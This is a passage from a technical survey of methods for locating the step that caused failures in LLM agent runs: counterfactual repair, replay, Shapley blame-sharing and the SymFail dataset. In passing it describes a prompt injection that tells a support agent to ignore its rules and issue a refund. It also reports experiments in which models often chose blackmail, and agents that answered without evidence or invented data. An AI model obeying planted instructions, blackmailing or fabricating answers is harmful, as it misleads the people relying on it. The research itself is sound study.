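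The bicycle-theft run shows why comparing the failed run with the rescued one could help. The auditor might first suspect the coder at step 5, where it dropped the date filter. A patch there could tell the coder to check the dates before counting. The coder would notice that the file was from 2023 and ask for another one, the web searcher would download the 2024 file, and the team would answer "Old Town". DoVer would stop here, with its suspicion of the coder confirmed. An auditor that compared the two runs could see that the rescued one included a second download, of a file from a different year, and would then have good reason to blame the web searcher at step 2 instead.

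Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the patch as a repair message that REFLECT adds to a recorded state of the conversation before the agent continues at temperature 0. Lin and colleagues also ran two kinds of control, which DoVer lacks. A placebo control tests whether the run recovers without a real repair, and a wrong-step control tests whether it recovers when the repair is applied somewhere other than the suspected step. If a message such as "check the dates" worked equally well at any step, its success at step 5 would be no reason to suspect step 5.

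The controls ran at temperature 0.2 and the repairs at 0, so the two differ in more than the message. The higher temperature may have been a sensible choice, because an unchanged run at temperature 0 will mostly repeat its original failure and make any repair look effective. At 0.2, the controls are more likely to recover by luck, so a low success rate among them would be fairly convincing evidence for the repairs. But the cleanest comparison would use the same temperature for both and give the controls a harmless message where the repair goes. Even at temperature 0, a few extra words can change what an agent does, and only a placebo of that kind would show how often this is enough to fix the run.

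Lin and colleagues tested REFLECT on four benchmarks that require an agent to combine several pieces of information. REFLECT located errors more accurately than every other method that used the same auditor, and its lead was largest on traces of structured tool calls. This may be because a tool call has explicit inputs, such as a file name or a date, so a patch can change just one and the auditor can easily see what else changed.

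REFLECT can also name a step when the correct answer is unavailable. A replay can then show that the result changed but not that it became correct, so the evidence must be weaker. The comparison between the two runs also depends on restoring the earlier state accurately, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Lin and colleagues do not report measuring that accuracy.

### CausalFlow: a score for every step

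DoVer and REFLECT both start from a suspected step that a language model picked from the trace. If the model overlooks the step that caused the failure, they may never test it. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by intervening at every step except the last. It is for single agents rather than teams, and it needs a trace in which the agent has recorded each piece of reasoning, tool call and tool result as a separate step.

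For each step, a language model writes three replacements, each meant to fix an error there with a small change. CausalFlow works out what would follow from each replacement and checks the final result. The causal responsibility score of step i is

CRS(i) = max over k = 1, 2, 3 of V(τ[i ← replacement k])

where τ[i ← replacement k] is the run that follows from the replacement, and V is 1 if that run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The score is therefore 1 if at least one of the three replacements rescues the run.

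Suppose an agent has to work out the price of four tickets at £12 each with a discount of £5:

| Step | What the agent wrote | A replacement that gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 4 = 46 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| 2 | 46 − 5 = 41 | 48 − 5 = 43 |
| 3 | The answer is £41 | Not tested |

Only step 1 contains a mistake, but both tested steps score 1 because a replacement at step 2 can undo that mistake. AgenTracer would stop at step 1, but CausalFlow keeps every step that scores 1, so its score identifies where a repair is possible rather than the one step that caused the failure.

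Bonagiri and colleagues report that most repaired runs have only one or two such steps, and they conclude that agent failures are often local. But one of their additional tests found more such steps in mathematics. They generated five replacements for each step in 100 failed runs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. At 615 steps, or about six per run, at least two of the five replacements succeeded. In mathematics, at least, it seems that correcting any one of many different steps can often repair a run. The same test on programming and web searches found only one or two such steps per run.

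The rule of one success in three also makes it more likely that a harmless step is marked as responsible by chance. If replacing a harmless step is followed by success one time in ten, a step with three replacements has a 27% chance of scoring 1. In a run with nine harmless steps, CausalFlow would then mark two or three of them as responsible on average. It has no placebo re-run to measure this effect.

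Bonagiri and colleagues report precision, which they define as the share of steps with a score of 1 that have a replacement which rescues the run. By this definition it should always be 100%, because a step scores 1 only if it has such a replacement, but the reported values range from 68% to 84%. These values may come from a second round of repairs, in which case 16% to 32% of the responsible steps could not be repaired again.

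On GSM8K, two more language models reviewed each attribution. CausalFlow averaged the step's score of 1 with each reviewer's confidence-weighted agreement and kept the step if the average was at least 0.5. This threshold is lenient, because a step could pass when one reviewer rejected it and the other partly agreed with full confidence. Even so, only 65% of the steps passed.

### Turning repairs into training pairs

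When several replacements at a step succeed, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the least. It measures this by comparing the original and the replacement word by word:

minimality = (m / L) · (1 − ½ · (length of original − length of replacement) / L)

Here m is the number of positions at which both have the same word, and L is the length of the longer one. Preferring small changes helps guard against edits that rewrite the solution, but the measure is crude. Because it compares words by position, one extra word at the start can make two otherwise identical steps look completely different. The printed formula also lowers the score when a replacement is shorter than the original and raises it when the replacement is longer, possibly because an absolute value is missing.

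Bonagiri and colleagues compared this measure with one that counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other. Among steps with more than one successful replacement, the two measures picked the same replacement 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time on the two web-search benchmarks.

The original step and the chosen replacement form a training pair. In the ticket example, the pair would be "12 × 4 = 46" and "12 × 4 = 48", both following the same question. Such pairs suit preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two responses. The labels in TracerTraj are used to train a separate model to find mistakes, whereas CausalFlow pairs could be used to train the agent itself to avoid them. Bonagiri and colleagues did not train a model on the pairs, so we don't yet know whether they help.

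### Repairs that ran and repairs that a model predicted

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but it did not continue most of these runs to see the outcome. On MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks, it ran the repaired code against tests. On the other three benchmarks, a language model predicted or graded the result of the changed trace. These benchmarks include SealQA Hard, a set of difficult questions that require web searches, and MedBrowseComp, a set of medical questions that also require them.

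| Benchmark | How CausalFlow checked a repair | Failed runs | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Ran the tests | 488 | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| GSM8K | Prediction | 330 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| SealQA Hard | Prediction | 146 | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| MedBrowseComp | Prediction | 335 | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

The last three columns show how much of each method's own set of failed runs it repaired, as a share. Self-Reflection is another older method, in which a model is told that its answer was wrong, writes an analysis of the mistake and tries again.

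Both older methods did better than CausalFlow on MBPP, the only benchmark on which CausalFlow verified its repairs by execution. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that CausalFlow's repairs changed less of the original, with an average minimality of 0.82 against 0.68 for Self-Refine, which helps someone who wants to know where the error was. The MBPP counts call for some caution because the 523 successes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 tasks listed.

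The remaining 354 repairs, almost two thirds of the total, rest on predictions. One passage in the appendix describes the GSM8K checks as deterministic execution, but the main text and the detailed description of the GSM8K experiment both describe prediction. The difference may be small for GSM8K, because a model can usually follow a few lines of arithmetic. It matters more for web searches. If a repair changes a search query, a real search could return pages the agent has never seen, and a model that doesn't run the search has to guess what they contain.

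Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 predicted repairs by hand on each of the two web-search benchmarks. After setting aside unclear cases, they agreed with the model on 20 of 22 repairs for SealQA Hard and 25 of 29 for MedBrowseComp. They lowered the repair rates accordingly, to 19.9% and 38.4%. This audit makes gross grading errors unlikely, but it cannot replace continuing the run, because a person reading a changed trace doesn't know what the agent would have done next either.

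CausalFlow also had a large lead on three of the benchmarks partly because its editing model was given the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. The published GSM8K prompts for Self-Refine and Self-Reflection do not include the answer. The accuracy gains also came from repairs guided by the correct answer, which an agent in ordinary use would not have. After repair, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 61.6% on MedBrowseComp and from 75.0% to 88.1% on GSM8K. The same model also reached 88.1% on GSM8K without CausalFlow when it could write its reasoning freely, so the repairs there only made up for the mistakes that came with the structured trace.

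Bonagiri and colleagues measured the effect of the answer by removing it from the editing prompt. On 21 runs from SealQA Hard, the share of replacements that succeeded fell from 62.6% to 41.4%. On MedBrowseComp, it fell from 64.7% to 58.7%. It hardly changed on GSM8K, where they had to use a different model, and on MBPP it rose from 54.3% to 60.6%. They suggest that the answer helps most when no program can check a repair and many repairs are possible. Another possibility is that an editor given the answer writes steps that lead the predicting model towards it. For example, a search query that includes the answer could easily lead the model to predict that the search would have succeeded, whereas code for MBPP still has to pass its tests. Continuing the web-search runs from their repaired steps would show how many of the predicted successes were real.

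## Causal Agent Replay: redrawing a step many times and splitting the blame

AgenTracer, DoVer and CausalFlow all replace a suspected action with a better one, written by a model that has seen the correct answer. Causal Agent Replay, which Shah released in June 2026, doesn't need a corrected action. It returns the agent to the point just before a step, has it choose again from the same information, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times for each step and counts how often the run still fails.

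Shah's main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call issues the refund, but it only carries out the decision from the step before. Redrawing each step should show this, because the agent may refuse if it makes the decision again, but will nearly always call the tool once it has decided on a refund.

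### A run as a series of draws

Shah treats a run as a structural causal model, a set of variables that each depend on earlier ones and on chance. At step k, the state s(k) is everything the agent can see: its instructions, the tool descriptions and the message history. The agent draws its action a(k) at random from a distribution π that depends on this state:

a(k) ~ π( · | s(k))

The tool then returns an observation o(k), and at the end a scoring function gives the run an outcome between 0 and 1. An intervention changes one of these variables, after which the agent decides everything later afresh. Causal Agent Replay has five:

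| Intervention | What changes at step k | Example from the bicycle-theft run |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The agent chooses again from the same distribution | The web searcher picks a file again |
| Force an action | The engineer sets the action | The web searcher downloads the 2024 file |
| Replace an observation | The engineer sets what the tool returns | The download delivers the 2024 file, whichever file the agent asked for |
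| Edit the context | The engineer changes the history the agent sees | The request now mentions checking the dates |
| Change the policy | Another model takes over from this step | A larger model acts from step 2 onwards |

The same intervention can lead to success once and failure the next time, so its result is a probability of failure. Shah estimates this probability from repeated continuations and reports a confidence interval. AgenTracer assigns a label based on a single rescued run, which is only one draw from the distribution of outcomes.

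### Choosing again and choosing correctly

Redrawing a step measures how much the outcome depended on what the agent happened to do, while forcing the correct action measures whether a better choice would have prevented the failure. The two measurements differ when an agent makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the 2023 file is the top search result and the web searcher always downloads it. A hundred redraws of step 2 would then all fail, giving an effect of zero, even though forcing the searcher to download the 2024 file would make the run succeed.

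*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows in a small simulated run that when a step always copies an earlier one, redrawing it has an effect of exactly zero, however much the outcome depends on that step. Mahale recommends reading each effect next to the share of redraws that changed the action, because a share of zero means the redraws never tested the step.

Using both interventions helps an engineer decide whether to retry a step or change the agent. If redrawing the step often rescues the run, the agent was probably unlucky, and a second attempt may be enough. If only a forced correction rescues it, the agent makes the mistake consistently and needs to be changed. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, describe a similar choice in reinforcement learning. They can compare an action with random behaviour, a reference agent or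 the same agent's typical behaviour, and use the last in training.

Redrawing also can't leak the answer, as AgenTracer's analyser might, because the agent that chooses again knows only what it knew the first time.

Another advantage is that a redrawn action is one the agent might really have taken. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether this matters for the written reasoning of language models in scenarios where the models often chose to blackmail someone. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they had written themselves or taken from other models or other runs had little effect on the rate of blackmail, and the models often ignored or quickly overwrote them. Sentences with similar meaning sampled from the model at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases the blackmail stopped altogether.

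These experiments edited one model's reasoning, not messages between agents, but a team might ignore an outside correction for similar reasons. If the web searcher sometimes gets step 2 right, one could avoid this by redrawing the step until the searcher picks the 2024 file and continuing only from those draws.

### Why a harmless early step looks guilty

Shah estimates the effect of a step by keeping the earlier steps as recorded, redrawing that step many times, and comparing the resulting failure rate with the recorded failure. The continuation also redraws every later step, which complicates the estimate.

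Suppose the web searcher finds the right file, the 2024 one, in 60% of attempts no matter how the orchestrator words its request, and the rest of the run depends only on which file it finds. Redrawing the orchestrator's harmless request at step 1 also reruns the web searcher, so the team succeeds in 60% of continuations.

Step 1 therefore appears to have an effect of 60 percentage points, the same as step 2. More re-runs would only make this misleading estimate more precise. Mahale proves that in every run of a simulated four-step chain, the harmless first step has the same measured effect as the retrieval step. In this chain, a coin toss decides what the retrieval step returns, a later tool call copies that result nine times in ten, and the other two steps have no influence on the outcome.

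Shah handles this with a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. In the bicycle run, redrawing steps 3 to 6 never helps once the 2023 file is in place. Step 2 is the latest step with an effect, so the rule correctly identifies the web searcher.

The rule works less well if the run has two points at which an agent could have rescued it. Suppose the coder has a 20% chance at step 5 of noticing the wrong dates and asking for another file, in which case the team succeeds. These are the chances of success after redrawing each step:

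| Step redrawn | Coder never notices the dates | Coder notices them one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1, orchestrator's request | 60% | 68% |
| 2, web searcher's download | 60% | 68% |
| 3, orchestrator's handover | 0% | 20% |
| 4, coder's first script | 0% | 20% |
| 5, coder drops the date filter | 0% | 20% |
| 6, orchestrator's answer | 0% | 0% |
| Step named by the rule | 2 | 5 |

The 68% in the last column is the 60% of runs with the right file plus a fifth of the remaining 40%. The rule now selects the coder, although choosing again at step 2 would have helped far more often.

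The rule's answer also depends on the number of re-runs per step. With ten re-runs, a step with a 20% chance of success usually succeeds about twice. A standard 95% bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, excludes zero only if at least four re-runs succeed. The rule would still name the web searcher about two thirds of the time. With forty re-runs, the more precise estimates would lead it to name the coder, whose effect is smaller, in about 97% of cases.

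Mahale ran the rule on 60 random runs of the simulated chain. It selected the tool call every time, although the retrieval had ten times the effect in Mahale's worked example. A second measure, which reuses the recorded run's randomness in later steps, selected the retrieval in 52 of the 60 runs. Mahale regards both answers as defensible. The rule finds where the outcome became settled, much like Chen and colleagues' rule about inevitable failure, while the second measure finds whose choice made the difference.

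This is a problem in the refund example. If the support agent still backed out one time in ten when it reached the tool call, enough re-runs would put the blame on the call under this rule, which Shah describes as a "category error".

### The drop from one step to the next

The same re-runs allow a different solution, which is to compare redrawing from step 2 with redrawing from step 3. Redrawing from step 3 keeps the web searcher's download and regenerates everything after it, so it serves as a placebo re-run for step 2. The difference between the two results is the contribution of step 2 alone. Canale and Soulis note that Shah's method does not report a comparison with a placebo at the same step.

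In the run with two rescue points, step 2 gets 68 − 20 = 48 points and step 5 gets 20 − 0 = 20. The harmless request gets 68 − 68 = 0.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied this idea to real coding tasks. If V(t) is the chance of success when the agent continues from the state after step t, the drop at step t is

Δ(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

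In a failed run, the drops add up to the chance of success the agent had at the start. Shen and colleagues measured them in 47 failed runs by a single agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. In 17 runs, one step accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the agent lost its chances more gradually, so naming a single step would leave out most of the loss.

They also found each run's point of no return, the earliest step after which they could be confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%. Shah's rule would choose nearly the same step. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop, so an engineer who followed the rule might look for the mistake too late in the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit to the code, often just after the agent had adopted a wrong idea about the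 bug.

Even the largest drop is hard to locate. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on their measured curves, it found the exact step in only 28% of trials, even with hundreds of re-runs per failure. *Before the Fall*, which also compares the chance of failure from an intermediate point with the chance from the start, classed 7 of 25 natural failures as unstable under replay. It recommends reporting uncertainty rather than assigning every failure a root cause.

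### Sharing the blame for a joint failure

Measuring drops has its own weakness when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose the bicycle team includes a checker, and the team fails only if the web searcher downloads the wrong file and the checker approves it. Each makes its mistake 30% of the time when its step is redrawn. At the start, the chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. After the wrong download it is 0.3, and after the approval it is 1. The drop in the chance of success is therefore 0.21 at the web searcher's step and 0.70 at the checker's. The checker gets more than three times the blame, although both agents are equally unreliable.

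The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, removes this dependence on who acted first. Here the players are the steps. Let v(S) be the chance of failure when the steps in the set S keep their recorded actions and the agents redraw all the others:

| Steps held at their recorded mistakes | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the web searcher's, or only the checker's | 0.3 |
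| Neither | 0.09 |

Holding both recorded mistakes fixed raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 1, so the two mistakes share 0.91 of the blame. The other 0.09 belongs to neither, because the team would fail that often on a fresh attempt.

The web searcher's contribution depends on what happens to the checker. If the checker's mistake is held fixed, adding the web searcher's mistake raises the chance of failure by 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. If the checker's step is redrawn, the increase is 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21. The same two figures apply to the checker. Using the larger figure for both agents would assign 1.40 in total, which is too much, and using the smaller would assign 0.42, which is too little.

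A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which one could add the steps to the held set. With two steps there are two orders, so each agent's share is

½ × 0.21 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.455

and the shares add up to 0.91. For n steps, the general formula is

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of steps in S. The number of orders grows very quickly with the length of the run, so Shah estimates the shares from a random sample of orders.

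Shah tested this on a simulated three-step run with the same probabilities, in which only the first two steps mattered. The estimator divided the blame accurately. It gave the first two steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, both within 0.015 of the correct 0.455, and gave the third about zero. The estimates also added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91, but this is a weaker test. The contributions in any one order add up to the total automatically, so the sum could be right even if the division were wrong.

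The single-step method does badly on this example. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, and this lowers the chance of failure by 0.91. Redrawing only the second step lowers it by 0.70, so the two effects add up to 1.61. The point-of-commitment rule would name only the second step.

Shapley values also assign no blame to a harmless early step. Some of the re-runs redraw the orchestrator's request but keep the web searcher's wrong download, and in those the request makes no difference. In the earlier run with two rescue points, the web searcher's share would be 0.54 and the coder's 0.14, which again add up to the 0.68 chance of success at the start.

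The drawback is that some re-runs combine actions that don't belong together. If we redraw the web searcher's step but keep the coder's, the team may have the correct 2024 file while the coder still reacts to a crash that didn't happen in the re-run. Li and colleagues avoid such combinations by keeping a recorded action only when the new run is in the same state as the old one. Otherwise, the agent chooses again.

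That suits small environments in which a run can return to an earlier path. In a team of language models, the state includes all previous messages, so rewording one request permanently changes the state. Redrawing the harmless request would then always redraw the download too, and the two steps would share the blame equally.

### From planted causes to real runs

Shah validated the method only on simulated models with known causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp count two such models and note that Shah doesn't report how often a restored run repeats the recorded actions. Simulations are a good way to check that an estimator computes what it should, but their effects are large and their runs are very short.

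In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) measured how consistent repeated replay is with a single agent in ALFWorld, the simulated household. At each of 172 points, Zhang ran the original action and four alternatives 16 times each, then repeated the experiment with fresh randomness. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.74 in size but only 0.33 in rank, so they often disagreed about which steps mattered more. Only 3 of the 172 effects in the second set were clearly different from zero. Zhang's comparison of the original action with the average of four alternatives differs slightly from Shah's, but these results suggest that no step might qualify in many cases if a rule requires an interval that excludes zero.

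The demonstrations also use mocked tools, which imitate real ones without taking real actions. With a live refund tool, re-running the support agent forty times could issue forty refunds.

Shah's method is for a single agent, but in principle it should carry over to a team, since each redraw can come from whichever agent acted at that step. A similar method, C3, fixes the history, samples alternative messages from one agent and measures how they affect the team's result, according to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026).

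Knowing how an action caused the failure would be especially useful in a team. Shah measures total effects, which include everything an action leads later agents to do. A direct effect excludes those reactions. In Mahale's chain, the retrieval changed the outcome by 0.5, half directly and half by changing the tool call.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) works out such a division for several agents. In one simulated case, a clinician followed an AI system's treatment advice for a patient with sepsis, and the treatment failed. Overriding the advice at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. The researchers attributed 46% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54% to the change in the patient's condition. They then used Shapley values to divide the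 46% between the clinician and the AI.

Shah leaves direct effects for later work, because isolating them requires the original and altered runs to use the same random numbers. This is hard with language models, since the two runs soon contain different text. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, have since made runs share random numbers for an agent that answers questions by searching a fixed set of documents. They tie each random number to a turn, a line and a position in the line, so a longer message at one turn doesn't shift the numbers used at the next.

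With separate randomness, their estimates rated a helpful decision as harmful, or the reverse, 21.7% of the time. Shared randomness reduced this to 6.9%. Surio and colleagues used the technique to train the agent, but it could also make replay more precise when explaining failures, if the tools are predictable and the engineer controls how the model samples its words.

Sharing random numbers still measures a total effect, so it can hide a real cause. In about one run in ten of Mahale's chain, the tool call reversed the retrieval instead of copying it. The retrieval's direct effect and its effect through the tool call then cancelled out, so the retrieval had a measured effect of exactly zero, even though it was the step that mattered most.

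## SymTrace: separating repair from a lucky second attempt

Many tools for repairing agent teams restart the whole task after a failure, often with feedback, and count the failure as repaired if the new answer is right. In August 2026, Luan and colleagues asked whether such tools correct the fault or only give the team another chance to avoid it. A right answer alone doesn't show that the fault was corrected, because a team can also succeed by chance.

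Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to study the question. It replays a failed run exactly up to a chosen point, then lets the agents act freely. They also collected and labelled 536 failures in a dataset called SymFail.

### Recording a run and replaying its beginning

While a team works, SymTrace records every request the agents send to a language model or a tool, and each result. It also records the order of these events and which ones depend on which. DoVer saves the team's state after every step, but SymTrace rebuilds that state by rerunning the same software and feeding it the recorded results.

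Suppose an engineer wants to replay the bicycle run from the web searcher's decision at step 2:

1. SymTrace restarts the team on the original task.
2. When the orchestrator sends its first request to the language model, SymTrace compares it with the recorded request. The content and the position in the run must both match.
3. If they match, SymTrace returns the recorded reply without calling the model. If they differ, it stops the replay and reports the first difference.
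4. The orchestrator's software processes the reply as it did the first time and moves on to its next request. SymTrace checks each request in this way until it reaches step 2.
5. At the web searcher's decision, SymTrace adds the engineer's advice, if there is any, and sends the request to the live model. Every later call to a model or tool is also live.

Stopping at the first mismatch keeps the replay from drifting unnoticed into a different run. But the method assumes that the team's software always reacts the same way to the same reply, and that SymTrace has recorded everything that could influence the software. Matching records can't prove that these assumptions hold, since Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restored environments with identical fingerprints could still behave differently from the original.

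Replay also restores only what the agents saw, not what they changed in the outside world. If an agent created a support ticket before the chosen point, SymTrace returns the recorded message that the ticket exists but does not create the ticket again. If someone has since reset the website, a later agent that looks for the ticket won't find it. This could affect many of Luan and colleagues' results, because 70 of their 200 tasks require the team to change something on a website. They kept all 536 failures in the evaluation, whether or not the continuation depended on such a change.

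### The 536 failures in SymFail

Of the 200 tasks, 33 are AssistantBench questions about the open web. The other 167 come from the 258-task hard subset of ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, in which agents work on private copies of websites such as an online shop, a forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. According to ServiceNow's *Hard Subset*, nearly half of those 258 tasks have a predicted success rate of 20% or less.

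Three multi-agent systems, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, attempted each task once. All their agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature 0. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed: 171 by AG2, 184 by CrewAI and 181 by Magentic-One.

Three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds then read each failed run independently. They looked for the earliest event at which an agent could have acted on an error that led to the failure. An event is smaller than a step and can be an agent's decision, a tool call, a tool's result or the final answer. The annotators also noted which of four symptoms, adapted from the MAST classification, were present at that event. A fourth annotator reviewed the evidence and set the final label.

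The table shows how often each symptom was the main one and how well the three annotators agreed on whether it was present at all. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Symptom | Main symptom in | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks an explicit requirement of the task | 125 runs | 0.70 |
| The agent repeats itself or makes no progress | 69 runs | 0.37 |
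| The agent meets or ignores an unresolved error or missing access | 203 runs | 0.72 |
| The agent's plan, action and result contradict each other | 139 runs | 0.69 |

Kappa was 0.62 for the choice of main symptom and 0.81 for the type of event. All three annotators picked the same event in 73.88% of the runs, and at least two did in 95.90%. This agreement is high for a task on which annotators often disagree, but they may have had few events to choose from, since three of the four failures printed in the appendix contain 5 to 15 events.

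Agreement on the complete label (every symptom and the event) was much lower, at 39%. In 100 runs, the fourth annotator chose a complete label that none of the other three had proposed. As with Who&When, nobody corrected the labelled event to test whether the run would then succeed.

### How often the same failure came back

Luan and colleagues first tested whether replay reproduces a failure more reliably than starting again. They restarted each failed task three times and replayed it three times from the labelled event without giving any advice. A language-model judge then decided whether each new run contained the same failure, meaning the same symptom, produced in the same way and at a corresponding point in the work.

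| | Full re-run | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure, average over all attempts | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

Almost a third of the full re-runs therefore did not repeat the recorded failure. Most of those must have failed differently, because in a separate test three full re-runs rescued only 6.90% of the cases. An engineer who restarts a team to reproduce a fault may end up studying a different one.

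Replay still did not reproduce the recorded failure in about a fifth of attempts, although all 6,159 replayed events matched the originals. One reason is that most prefixes were short. In 71% of cases, only two or three events were replayed before the team resumed. Replay's advantage over a full re-run was 9.80 percentage points in those cases, 17.76 points with four to eight replayed events, and 25.69 points with nine or more.

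The labelled event and everything after it also happen afresh. On one task, AG2 started from the same prefix three times and gave a different unsupported answer each time, without using a tool between the prefix and the answer. Another task asks for a route from Stephen King's home town to the nearest national park. Wikipedia's interface answered the team's request normally in the original run but returned error 429 (too many requests) in the replay. The replayed run also failed, but for a reason unrelated to the recorded mistake.

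Errors by the judge probably account for only a small part of the gap. In a manual check of 72 judgements, Luan and colleagues confirmed five errors and left three cases undecided. After weighting the sample, they estimated that 3% to 7% of all judgements were wrong. In all five errors, the judge had missed a real reproduction, so the true reproduction rates may be slightly higher than the table shows.

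If every replay had the same 80.78% chance of reproducing its failure, all three attempts would do so in 0.8078³, or 52.7%, of cases. The table shows 52.43%, so the misses seem to be spread more or less at random across the dataset rather than concentrated in a small group of cases. For full re-runs, the same calculation gives 31.4%, well below the observed 41.42%, so some failures recur much more reliably than others when a team starts again.

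### Repair rates with and without guidance

Luan and colleagues then compared six ways of repairing the 536 failures. Three of them restart the whole task and allow up to three attempts:

- **Full re-run:** the team learns that an earlier attempt was unsuccessful or uncertain, but not what went wrong.
- **Reflection:** the team sees its previous answer and has to consider why it may be wrong.
- **Critique:** the team sees its previous answer with a fixed reminder to check its assumptions and evidence.

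The other three use SymTrace to replay the run up to one step, add advice there, and let the team continue once. One picks the last step, one a random step, and one a suspicious step.

To find a suspicious step, a program applies simple rules for the four symptoms to each event. A rule might flag an agent that requested the same web address twice or answered a question about a website without reading any page. A language model then confirms or rejects the matches. A score combines the model's confidence with features such as the event's type and position, and the first event to score at least 0.5 becomes the target. The advice lists the symptoms and quotes the evidence from the trace.

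Neither the agent receiving this advice nor the model that checks the symptoms is given the correct answer, so the answer can't leak into the repair as it could with AgenTracer, DoVer and CausalFlow.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-run | Up to 3 | 37 | 6.90% |
| Reflection | Up to 3 | 23 | 4.29% |
| Critique | Up to 3 | 20 | 3.73% |
| Generic advice at a random step | 1 | 20 | 3.73% |
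| Generic advice at the last step | 1 | 7 | 1.31% |
| Specific advice at a suspicious step | 1 | 108 | 20.15% |

Reflection and critique both did slightly worse than starting again without feedback on all three systems, but the differences could be due to chance. The critique was the same text for every failure, and no separate critic read the run, so these results provide little evidence about how well a critic that examines the trace would do.

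Specific advice at a suspicious step gave the best results on every system. It repaired 25.00% of CrewAI's failures, compared with 3.80% for full re-runs. The gap was smallest on AG2 (16.37% against 8.19%) but still statistically significant.

Luan and colleagues consider the comparison conservative because the guided method had only one attempt. However, its 536 interventions used 1,328 recorded calls to the language model, while all the full re-runs together used 1,021. The guided method still repaired more than twice as many failures per call.

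Full re-runs averaged only about two calls for every three attempts, which is odd because a team needs at least one call to produce any answer. Either some attempts crashed before making a call or the count is incomplete. If many attempts crashed, 6.90% would underestimate what a working team can achieve by trying again.

The recovery rate also depends on the tasks and the model. Luan and colleagues used one model on tasks chosen for their difficulty, and they acknowledge that other models might behave differently.

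### Successful runs that failed when repeated

Re-running can also turn a success into a failure. Luan and colleagues took 54 runs that had succeeded and repeated each three times with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once. A single success from one of these teams was only weak evidence that it could do the task, even at temperature 0.

This gives a rough estimate of how many recoveries to expect by chance. If a team's first and second attempts at a task have the same chance of success, successes should turn into failures about as often as failures turn into successes. At the observed rate, about 34 of the 64 originally successful runs would fail if repeated once, so about 34 of the 536 failed runs should succeed on one repeat without any repair. Full re-runs, which had up to three attempts, rescued 37.

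The guided method's 108 repairs are about three times that estimate, so lucky second attempts are unlikely to explain most of them. The estimate is approximate because it treats the guided continuation as a fresh start, and a team that resumes halfway might have a better or worse chance than one that starts again.

### An accepted answer without the evidence

One of the 37 recoveries shows why a correct answer may not indicate a repair. An AssistantBench question asks how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The CrewAI team needed weather records, but the pages loaded their data dynamically, and the text the team extracted did not include that data.

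None of the three methods that restart the task solved this problem. With reflection and with critique, the team reported that it could not determine the rate, and the evaluator counted both attempts as failures. In the full re-run, the team answered 30.00% and said it had relied on general historical patterns, but the evaluator accepted the answer.

A guess had a fair chance here. The period includes only ten New Year's Eves, so the true rate must be a multiple of 10%, and anyone who knows Chicago's climate can rule out most of those values. *AssistantBench* (2024) also gives partial credit for numbers close to the correct one. Luan and colleagues do not say whether 30% was exactly right.

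The evaluator therefore rewarded the team that guessed and penalised the two that were honest about the missing data. This may partly explain why reflection and critique did worse, since both encourage a team to doubt an unsupported answer. The prompts for all three methods made guessing more likely because they required only a final answer and a short note about what evidence would be needed, which a team could write without opening a page.

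The same problem could affect the 108 guided repairs, because the same evaluators judged them. Luan and colleagues recommend checking whether a repair corrected the original fault, but report no such check for these runs. One could read the rescued traces and count how many answers came from a page the team had opened.

Such a check would be especially useful because the set-up may be faulty. WebArena-Verified writes website addresses as placeholders, such as "\_\_GITLAB\_\_", and ServiceNow's software replaces them with real addresses when a user supplies a configuration file. Two of the four failures printed in the SymFail appendix still contain placeholders.

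In one of them, AG2 had to work out the refund for orders cancelled in February 2023. It tried to open "\_\_SHOPPING\_\_" as a web address, added "https://" when that failed, and then answered 58.99 without seeing any orders. The correct answer was 406.53. In the other, CrewAI invented a "Product A" and a "Product B" with prices, then noted that it would need to browse the shop's administration page to get the real data.

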